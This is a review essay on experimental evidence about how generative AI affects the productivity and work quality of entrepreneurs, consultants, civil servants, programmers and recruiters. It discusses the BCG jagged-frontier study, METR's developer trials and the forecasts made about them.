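The clearest contrary result comes from small businesses. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook adverts from May 2023. They ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave some of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five pieces of practical advice. The others received a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed the owners' revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began.

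| Owners | Effect on revenue and profit, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | no detectable change |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8–10% worse |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% better |

Regression to the mean cannot explain this result. The researchers split both groups at the same median and adjusted for earlier performance, so good or bad luck before the trial should have affected both groups equally. The loss among weaker owners is fairly well established. The gain among stronger owners could be chance, because its interval includes zero. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that these owners "may have benefited".

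The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two groups, which is 0.27 standard deviations. If the adviser had worked equally well for both, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.013 (the *p*-value). The researchers had registered three such comparisons in advance, the other two by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. Multiplying the *p*-value by three to allow for this gives 0.04, still below the usual 5% limit.

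The reason for the difference is less certain. In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. In the journal version they found no such difference in the questions or the advice, and concluded that the two groups had put different parts of the advice into practice. A support agent can paste in a suggested reply, but an owner has to judge whether a suggestion to cut prices suits her shop, and she bears the loss if it doesn't.

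### Skill at using the AI

Anand and Idan (2026) suggest in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that the relevant skill may be skill with the AI itself. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. On an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 0.56 out of 1 on average, against 0.48 for the others.

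The ability to write good requests and to filter and check the answers predicted who gained from ChatGPT, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little prior knowledge gained more than others if they had this ability, and much less if they lacked it. A list of topics in a sensible order raised the average score of beginners with ChatGPT from 0.38 to 0.45 and seemed to help those with little AI skill most, though both findings are only weakly significant.

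This is a much weaker study than the Kenyan one. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups that sat the exam may no longer have been comparable. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured skill with AI, first listing it among students' self-ratings and later describing it as inferred from their behaviour. The exam tested knowledge rather than output at work.

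Still, the finding has some support elsewhere. Brosch's apprentices gained more if they rated their own AI skills above the median, especially their ability to use the tools, and the more educated Argentines used the assistant better. Differences in skill with AI may therefore create new inequality even where AI narrows existing gaps.

### Drafts to send, advice to carry out

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* concludes that less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks and that more skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. The experiments here better fit a slightly narrower pattern, in which the gap between the two groups narrows when the AI's output can serve as most of the finished work, and stays or widens when users have to choose among suggestions and carry them out.

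An AI can largely produce a support reply, a memo to a boss or a short program, so a weak worker who uses the output gets most of the benefit without being able to write it. But the value of advice on running a shop depends on what the owner chooses to do with it. If people who write badly also tend to judge badly, a tool that only writes closes the gap in writing but not the gap in judgment. The gap between weaker and stronger consultants narrowed when they used GPT-4 on suitable tasks, as one would expect from this.

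The condition is plausible but not well established. Nobody has yet randomised it, for example by giving some shop owners a finished advert and others advice on advertising. The support agents and the Kenyan owners also differed in country, tool, pay, length of study and measure of success, and any of these could explain the different results. The condition was also proposed after the results were known, and there are few contrary results.

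Programming does not fit this pattern neatly. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, although AI-written code is about as close to finished output as such tools get. In the pooled trials of GitHub Copilot, by contrast, less experienced programmers gained more. Where experienced developers gain more, the reason may be that code that runs is not always code a team can maintain, and it takes experience to tell the difference.

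In a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers, who gains from AI depends on how closely workers' skills in different tasks are correlated and on what the AI can do, and inequality need not move in one direction as AI improves. Results from GPT-3 or GPT-4 may therefore be a poor guide to who will gain from the agents of late 2026, which can carry out many steps that the earlier tools could only recommend.

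### Output and pay

The claim that everyone gains is not generally true. The best support agents did not solve more problems per hour, and the weaker Kenyan owners lost money. But both trials that tested the narrower claim, that novices can do unfamiliar work with AI, supported it, at least while the novices had the tool. Timothy Lee expected the most capable to pull ahead, which fits some of the evidence from Kenya but none from the support agents.

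The claim that costly expertise loses value is about both output and pay. The output gap between weaker and stronger workers narrowed in the support study and among the Argentines. None of these experiments tracked wages, so it is unknown whether pay followed. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay, and they thought the assistant might have raised those bonuses. They also said that firms tend to raise the targets when too many agents hit them.

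## Checking quality: tasks on which AI made the work worse

A weak worker who copies an AI's draft catches up only if the draft is good. If the draft is wrong, a weak worker or an expert may hand in something worse than they would have written unaided. Smith and roon expected the person's editing to prevent this, and forecast that a person and an AI together would outperform either alone. Testing that forecast requires experiments that measure the quality of the work as well as the time it takes.

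The best-known experiment took place in May and June 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), with 758 consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final results in March 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, two and a half years after their working paper. They use *jagged frontier* to mean the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks that seem similarly difficult but on which it fails. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, gave an example in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a 2023 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. GPT-4 wrote good sonnets, but its 50-word poems kept coming out too long or too short, though a person might think the two equally hard to write. The poems missed the word count because GPT-4 processes text in fragments called tokens, not in words.

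Every consultant first did a task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to continue without AI, with GPT-4 in a chat window, or with GPT-4 and a short course of videos and documents on writing good prompts. Of the consultants, 385 developed an idea for a new shoe and the other 373 solved a business case.

The consultants had volunteered, and most were early in their careers. The results affected their bonuses, and supervisors heard who performed in the top 20%. Senior BCG staff wrote the tasks, the firm collected the data, and three of the nine co-authors ran the experiment on BCG's side. BCG therefore had a stake in the outcome, though the published results include a failure that reflects poorly on its staff.

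### Ideas for a new shoe

The shoe task had 18 questions and took 90 minutes. Consultants proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected market, divided customers into groups, drafted a press release and wrote an inspirational memo to employees. The last question asked for an outline of a 2,500-word article. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests for this kind of work. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question.

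| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Average grade | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On average, the two groups with GPT-4 answered 12.2% more questions, reached the last one in 25.1% less time and got 32% higher grades. The time saved is equivalent to about a third more output per hour. Nobody could leave early, so the consultants with GPT-4 had 25 to 29 minutes left for the last question, an article outline, while those without AI had about six.

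The 2023 working paper reported a 40% gain in quality, a figure that *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) still repeats. The percentage depends on who grades the answers. The students gave the group without AI an average of 4.4, and the gain from AI was 1.4 points, or 32%. GPT-4 graded the same answers and gave the group without AI an average of 7.1, so a similar gain of 1.3 points came to 18%. Design students with footwear experience regraded all 18 answers and found a gain of 1.7 points, or 37%. When they judged only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gain was about half a point, or 13%. Every type of grader preferred the work done with AI, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

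The evidence that weaker consultants gained more from AI is less solid than it looks. The Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the lower half improved by 31% and the upper half by 11%. Mollick's post had put the weakest consultants' gain at 43%. But the comparison includes only consultants who had AI, and it measures their grades on the shoe task against their earlier grades on a shorter task about a new drink.

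Regression to the mean would produce this kind of difference even if AI helped both halves equally. Consultants who scored a point higher on the drink task scored, on average, only 0.17 points higher on the shoe task. Two-thirds of the consultants had AI for the shoe task, which may explain some of the narrowing, but much of the early gap probably came from luck or from some consultants having better ideas about drinks in particular.

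### Which brand to invest in

The other consultants advised the chief executive of a fictional company with three brands, for men, women and children. They had to choose the brand most worth investing in to increase revenue and explain their choice in a note of 500 to 750 words. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and a file of interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Given the instructions and both documents, GPT-4 missed those details and recommended the wrong brand.

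The consultants had up to an hour. BCG colleagues marked each recommendation right or wrong. Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, rated each note from 1 to 10 for clear, coherent and persuasive reasoning. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first two.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
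| Grade for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Right notes per hour of work | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong notes per hour of work | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 lowered the share of right answers by 14 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 24), and GPT-4 with the course lowered it by 25 points (14 to 35). The average fall is 19 points, or 23% of the starting level of 84%. The paper's abstract describes the 19-point fall as "19% less likely". The share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 16% to 35%.

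The consultants with GPT-4 worked fast enough to produce as many right notes per hour as the others. But the group that took the course also produced nearly four times as many wrong notes per hour as the group without AI. These would do no harm if someone could spot and discard them without effort, but a real client has no answer key, and one who invests in the wrong brand may lose far more than the price of the note.

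### How a convincing answer does harm

Wrong notes written with GPT-4 were also more coherent, on average, than right notes written without AI. They scored roughly 7 for coherence, while right notes written without AI averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. A manager who judged only the quality of the argument would therefore usually have preferred a wrong note written with AI to a right one written without it. The gap between wrong notes with and without AI, about 1.4 to 1.8 points, is a rough estimate because only about 20 consultants without AI gave a wrong answer.

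Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that consultants relied too much on the AI, but their evidence is indirect. Most consultants could solve the case without AI, while those with GPT-4 spent less time on it and got it wrong more often. The researchers did not measure or randomly vary how much the consultants checked the AI's output.

Other studies give the explanation some support. In an earlier experiment that Mollick describes, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. Those with the better AI became careless, overlooked some brilliant applicants and made worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer AI or none. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. It also cites a study of web search in which people using a language model worked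 faster but tended to accept its wrong answers.

Nothing in GPT-4's reply showed that the case was beyond it, since a language model produces a confident memo even when asked the wrong kind of question. BCG's consultants could have found the error only by reading the interviews carefully against the spreadsheet, which is most of the work of solving the case. In the earlier formula for the time a task takes with AI, proper checking would have taken nearly as long as doing the job by hand. However, each consultant saw only one of the two kinds of task, so the experiment can't show whether people who had just benefited from AI would fail to notice that the next task was beyond it.

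The course on writing requests helped slightly on the shoe task, where GPT-4 was strong. Grades were 0.17 points higher with the course than with GPT-4 alone, a difference unlikely to be chance. On the brand case, consultants who took the course were right 11 percentage points less often than those with GPT-4 alone and finished five minutes sooner. The difference in time is statistically significant, but the difference in right answers is significant only at the looser 10% level. The course may also have made people trust the tool more. That would fit the data science trial by Wiles and colleagues, in which BCG consultants also took a short course and came away overestimating ChatGPT.

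A small formula shows when this kind of trust does damage. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI's answer is right, and *d* the share of its wrong answers that the user notices and puts right. If the user never spoils a right answer, the share of right results is:

q = a + (1 − a) × d

The brand case was one that GPT-4 got wrong, so *a* was close to zero and the consultants' success rate of about 65% is an estimate of *d*. Consultants without AI were right 84% of the time. On a mix of similar cases, people with AI would do better than people without it only if:

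a > (0.84 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65)

That comes to about 55%. If the AI solved nine in ten such cases and users still caught two-thirds of its errors, 96% of results would be right, a large improvement. But the experiment with recruiters suggests that users may stop checking as the tool improves. If the AI is right in 80% of cases and nobody checks, 80% of results will be right, which is worse than consultants did without AI.

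### A task chosen to fail

BCG and the researchers picked the brand case because GPT-4 failed at it. They tested candidate tasks several times before the experiment, and Mollick writes that it was hard to find one that skilled people could solve and the AI could not. The case they chose exploited GPT-4's blind spots, so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer. The 19-point fall is therefore not an estimate of how often, or how much, AI harms ordinary consulting work.

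The same is true of the gains on the shoe task, since the researchers chose those questions to suit GPT-4. To predict the effect on a consultant's whole week, a firm would need to know what share of the work resembles each task, which the experiment does not measure. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that testing only one task outside the frontier is a limitation. They registered their analysis plan in advance, but it did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

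The objection doesn't change the finding that people who were good at this kind of work did it worse because they had an AI, even though they didn't have to use its answer. Most forecasts from 2022 and early 2023 left out this possibility. Harm also appeared in studies that had not chosen tasks to show it. The best support agents' solution rate fell slightly, and the programmers with Cursor took longer.

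The case is also old. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. *Harnessing Abundance* likewise treats the result as a snapshot of 2023 and 2024. Newer models may well find the clue in the interviews, but there seems to be no published rerun of the case, with or without consultants.

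Tests of models working alone give a rough idea of their progress. Mercor's *Best AI models for consulting associates (June 2026)* ranks models by how well their answers to 100 consulting tasks meet a list of criteria. The best model, GPT 5.2 Codex, scored 66.9%. Mercor offers the services of human consultants to close the remaining gap, so it benefits if the gap looks large. The test covers written analysis, not work that a model carries out in many steps with tools.

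Such a score can't show how well a person works when relying on the model, which also depends on how many of its errors the person catches. A better design would randomly assign people to different models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) did this with more than 500 participants, who worked on consulting, data analysis or management tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Such an experiment could measure how the harm changes from one model to the next if it included cases like BCG's, in which the easy answer is wrong.

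### Civil servants with Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) includes a small test on tasks chosen for their reported time savings. The British government department gave 1,000 staff a licence from October to December 2024. About 70% were volunteers, and the department picked the rest at random. Its evaluators asked licence holders to keep a diary of each use for a week and analysed 300 of the diaries. They then watched staff do short examples of the kinds of work with the best and worst reported time savings.

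Six people did these tasks with Copilot, and five colleagues in similar roles did them without it. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without | Time with / without (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |
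| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making slides | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 |

Each number comes from only a few people, so one poor analyst could reverse the result in a row, and the evaluators warn that differences in skill may explain the results. Still, the pattern is similar to the one at BCG, with gains in writing or condensing text and losses in working out what the figures meant. Making slides with Copilot took 42% less time, so it would have looked like a success if the evaluation had measured only speed.

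The diaries suggest that people notice losses from Copilot more readily when making slides than when analyzing data. Users were satisfied with Copilot in only 54% of slide-making cases, and in 30% of those cases they reported spending more time on checking than they would have without it. In data analysis, they were satisfied in at least 74% of cases and estimated that Copilot saved them two hours per analysis, or 0.6 hours after the evaluators subtracted time spent on unused results and on tasks that people did only because they had the tool. But when observers timed the work, analysis took longer with Copilot and scored worse. The reason may be that an ugly slide is obvious, while a spreadsheet can look fine and still be wrong. If so, people will drop AI fairly quickly for jobs where its failures are visible and keep using it where they aren't.

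About 22% of diary writers said they had seen false or misleading statements from Copilot, 43% said they had not, and 11% weren't sure. These shares reflect only errors that people noticed. Staff in legal and policy jobs, where exact wording can matter, found the tool less useful than those in human resources or communications.

A larger trial in the same government had more positive results but used a weaker measure of quality. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 3,549 staff used Microsoft 365 Copilot from October 2024 to March 2025. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents said the quality of their work had improved. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used surveys, interviews and statistical analysis, and the 73% is users' opinion of their own work. Users can miss errors in that work, and BCG consultants who recommended the wrong brand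 in a fluent note would probably also have said that GPT-4 improved it.

### Finding, packaging and creating

The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* describes a project that ran with the engineering group Liebherr until July 2025. Employees researched information, summarised material and developed ideas, some with AI and some without. Many tasks went much faster with AI. Its effect on quality varied by the kind of task, but the university's summary doesn't specify where quality rose or fell and includes no figures. Employees who had performed worse beforehand gained most, which narrowed the gap to the best.

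Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about errors suggests why quality would depend on the task. A worker can check a summary against the original report, but she can check a fact she doesn't know only by searching for it herself. That fits the British civil servants' good results on summaries. But BCG's consultants had the documents and still made errors, because the wrong answer agreed with the spreadsheet and only the interviews contradicted it.

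AI can also make people's work more alike, a loss that doesn't show in the grade for any single piece. *Towards Generative Monoculture?* (Bottesch, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 99 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial corporation did similar tasks of finding, packaging and creating knowledge. Work done with AI was more alike in style and content than work done without it. In the BCG experiment, consultants using AI got higher grades for their shoe ideas, but the ideas varied less from one consultant to another.

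The similarity of AI-assisted ideas matters little to a consultant who needs one good idea. A firm that asks a hundred people for ideas and picks the best wants varied ideas, and with AI it may get better ideas on average but fewer surprising ones. Bottesch found early signs that more advanced requests and more critical handling of the AI's answers reduce this similarity. The Ulm researchers recommend much the same.

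### Person and AI against the better of the two

Smith and roon's forecast clearly failed in BCG's brand case. People working alone were right 84% of the time, while people working with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time. GPT-4 alone gave the wrong answer.

The forecast remains untested on the shoe task, because no group submitted GPT-4's answers without a consultant. Editing may have added little, though. According to BCG's own account of the experiment, about 90% of participants did better with GPT-4 on the creative task, and they did best when they did not try to improve its output. That agrees with Noy and Zhang's finding that ChatGPT's raw text scored as well as texts that people had edited. When the AI's draft is already better than the editor's own work, each change has a good chance of making it worse.

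The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Combinations of people and AI fell short by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, but results differed by type of task, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the researchers work. Combinations often fell short when people had to make a decision and showed more promise when they had to create something. They also tended to do better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone. The contrast between BCG's two tasks fits the first pattern. The brand case goes against the second, because the consultants were far better than GPT-4 and still did worse when they worked with it. A person who is better than the AI can usually tell when to overrule it, but here GPT-4's error was hard to see.

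Doctors and AI have done better together in a different arrangement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined both kinds of diagnosis were significantly more accurate than groups of doctors or of AI models alone, because people and machines made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

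This works only as long as the person and the machine make different errors. If a doctor reads the machine's diagnosis first and adopts it, the doctor's opinion is no longer independent. Something similar may have happened to the consultants who adopted GPT-4's choice of brand.

Some consultants got good results from GPT-4 on both kinds of task, and the researchers described two ways of working among them. *Centaurs* kept the parts of the job they were best at and gave the rest to the AI. *Cyborgs* went back and forth with it throughout, for example by starting a sentence and letting GPT-4 finish it. These descriptions come from watching people who had succeeded, so they don't show that the same habits would have helped the others. More careful consultants may prefer to work that way.

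There is less randomised evidence on how to divide the work between people and AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that in the Procter & Gamble workshop, AI mainly improved the ideas people produced, while human judgement remained valuable for choosing among them. In the creative-writing experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, heavy use of AI drafts made stronger writers' work worse. The experiment also tested AI as a "sounding board" that commented on a person's draft without writing one, which tended to help less skilled writers and did not harm the experts.

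In Smith and roon's "sandwich" workflow, a person supplies the idea and then corrects the AI's draft. But at BCG, all the consultants with AI could ask GPT-4 for a recommendation before forming their own, and none of the three groups had to choose a brand before consulting it.

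## Comparing forecasts of a single experiment with its result

Smith and roon gave no figure for how often a consultant with GPT-4 would pick the right brand, so comparing their forecast with BCG's result took some interpretation. The comparison is much clearer when people forecast one experiment's result in numbers before anyone knows it. Such forecasts seem to be rare for AI at work. METR collected them for its 2025 trial of programmers with Cursor. On average, every group of forecasters expected AI to save time, but the programmers took longer with it.

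### Three groups of forecasters

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who maintained open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old, averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict reviewers. The tasks were bug fixes and new features, and the programmers split larger tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible.

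Before the simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on a task, the programmer estimated how long it would take with AI and how long without. Programmers could use AI on 136 tasks but not on the other 110. On average, they forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to forecast the result. They knew the design of the trial, the projects and how much experience the programmers had with AI tools. They could earn up to $50 (about a third of them up to $100), and earned less the further their forecast was from the result. At the $50 rate, someone who guessed the economists' average would have received about $18.

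The table applies each forecast to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 61 | +64% |
| Machine-learning specialists, beforehand | 62 | +61% |
| Programmers, beforehand | 76 | +32% |
| Programmers, afterwards | 80 | +25% |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |

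The economists were off by 58 percentage points and the programmers by 43. The most pessimistic machine-learning specialist expected no change. At least one economist expected a slowdown of 82%, far larger than the one the experiment found.

The measured 19% is an adjusted figure. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on a simple comparison of averages, but chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. The programmers had expected those to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore estimated this equation:

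log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here *AI* is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and *β* is the difference in log time between the two cases for tasks that the programmers expected to be equally long. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a *β* of about 0.17 gives the 19%.

The adjustment works because the programmers could roughly predict which tasks would take longer, even though they were wrong about how AI would affect the time needed. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with AI.

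### Why the work took longer

The programmers did not have to use AI, so those who judged their own speed well should have lost little or no time, because they could have closed Cursor when they noticed it slowing them down. Becker and colleagues therefore count the programmers' optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. They examined 21 possible causes, found some evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten.

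Another likely cause is that the programmers knew their projects well. They lost more time with AI on kinds of task they had often done before. One programmer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI, though nobody measured the time saved. The size of the projects probably mattered too. Programmers complained that the AI made odd changes in distant parts of the code, which they had to find and remove.

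The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One programmer said that a strange-looking line of code may have to stay because older versions of the software depend on it, and that it is very hard to tell the model this.

Finally, the AI's output was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them read every line of AI-written code, and just over half often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, threw away the result and did the job by hand. In the earlier formula for the time a task takes with AI, there is a saving only if:

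p + c < (1 − f) × h

If a task takes an hour by hand and half the drafts are useless, AI saves time on average only if writing the request and checking the draft take less than 30 minutes together. Experts working on their own code need little time by hand (a low *h*), so the request and check must be even quicker.

Screen recordings fit this account. When the programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write requests, wait for the output, and review it. They were idle slightly more often.

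One possible cause, still unsettled, is that people may accept slower work if it is easier. Some of the programmers found working with AI easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If AI did make the work less tiring, they gained a benefit that completion times don't measure.

### How much sixteen people can show

Twelve of the 16 programmers were slower with AI. The lower end of the interval is a slowdown of only 2%, and it moves somewhat closer to zero if the calculation also allows for how the result might differ with another 16 programmers. So the true slowdown could be much smaller than 19%, and perhaps there was none. The evidence against the forecasts is much stronger, because the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, which is 26 points away from even a 2% increase.

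The result held up in several checks. Programmers reported their own hours, but measuring the same tasks by the length of their screen recordings gave nearly the same slowdown (25% against 24%). About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end, so the amount of rework they would need was unknown. Extreme assumptions about that rework moved the estimated slowdown to 14% or 23%. The explanations for the slowdown are less certain because they rely on comparing small groups of tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn against trusting any single one.

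Critics objected that the programmers were new to the tool, since only 44% had used Cursor before. The one programmer who reported more than 50 hours of practice finished roughly 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second programmer admitted to misreporting their experience, which was over 100 hours. That programmer had been slower with AI, and counting both reduces the gain to about zero.

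In a reply reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, the research team said that people who have used AI for years may have become worse at working without it. Their measured gain would then be larger even if the AI were no better. The team also pointed out that the forecasters had known about the programmers' experience and were still far too optimistic.

Becker and colleagues do not claim that the slowdown applies to most programmers. They think their findings are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where a person's own knowledge helps less.

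### Programmers who would not work without AI

By August 2025, when METR began its second trial, many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers on 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR writes time savings as negative numbers, so its "speedup of -18%" means tasks took 18% less time.

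| Group | Change in time with AI | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because so many programmers refused to join or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. One programmer from the first trial was "torn" between wanting to help and wanting to keep using AI.

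This is a selection effect, and randomisation doesn't remove it, because randomisation makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that are submitted. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time for six of them by 5% and for the other four by 60%. If she submits only the six, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 5%, while her real saving over all ten jobs is 27%.

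Some submitted tasks also went missing later. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That is plausible for the time people save on the tasks they now do, but less clear for the value of their work. The programmer who withheld jobs that took two hours with AI and 20 without might never have started some of them without AI. If a job was not worth 20 hours, doing it in two gains less than 18 hours' worth of value.

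TFD (2026) roughly estimated the effect of the missing tasks in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the published data. AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% where programmers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the programmer who gained most. If half of all the data were missing and showed similarly high gains, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, calculated no intervals and deliberately favoured high numbers, so the 20% is a scenario that TFD does not offer as a best guess.

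METR has proposed shorter, better-paid trials or a return to set tasks. Another option is to assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join, since half would have to work without AI. METR seems to have published no later trial of this kind.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Without a usable trial, the evidence for the newest tools is mostly self-reported. The technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported a far larger gain in speed (3 times) than in the value of their work (1.4 to 2 times). METR expected such a gap, because people with AI take on tasks that are now quick to do but not very important. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but that her project hardly needs.

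The respondents also estimated past gains. Their median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. March 2025 falls in the middle of the Cursor trial, whose programmers felt a similar gain while AI was slowing them down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the trial doesn't refute their answers. But it does show that people could remember a modest gain from early 2025 even if AI had caused a loss.

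The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its employees lower their estimates because they know about the Cursor trial, though they may lower them too much, or their work may suit AI less.

Other methods have their own problems. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of its employees' sessions with Claude Code. For seven people in January 2026, it estimated that the tasks they did with the agent went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The analyst who made the estimate treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One reason is that the figures cover only work done with the agent. If one hour of an eight-hour day goes to a job that AI makes ten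 times as fast, the day's work now takes 7.1 hours, a productivity gain of 13%.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This assumes that the code is as good per line as before and no wordier. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

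People don't always overestimate how much time AI saves them. Peng's freelancers, who were building a small program from scratch, underestimated how much time Copilot had saved them. To estimate the saving, people have to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool, and the two trials give little reason to expect them to err in the same direction each time.

### Recruiters who expected too little

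Forecasters were too pessimistic about a hiring experiment in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the experiment, run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. A recruiter would interview 13,557, an AI voice agent that introduced itself as an AI would interview 40,103, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. Of those offered the choice, 78% picked the AI.

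The agent spoke with applicants, usually by phone, following the same guide as the recruiters and asking its own follow-up questions. A human recruiter then read or listened to each interview, looked at the applicant's scores in a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

After the experiment, 173 of the firm's recruiters predicted how applicants interviewed by the AI had done compared with the others.

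| Outcome | Recruiters who expected lower | Equal | Higher | Actual change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 36% | 49% | 15% | +12% |
| Still employed after a month | 48% | 39% | 13% | +17% |

Only about one recruiter in seven got either direction right. The offer rate rose from 8.70% to 9.73% of applicants, a relative increase of about 12%. The sample sizes imply an interval of roughly 5% to 18% for that increase, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

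These forecasts are harder to interpret than METR's. The recruiters predicted a direction but no size, so nobody can calculate how far off they were. They also answered after the experiment had ended, and 98 of them had judged applicants who took part in it, which should have made the question easier. The recruiters' own decisions produced the higher offer rate, since most of them gave better interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed. They may not have noticed this pattern, much as the programmers did not notice their own slowdown. Some may also not have wanted to predict success for a tool that could take over part of their job.

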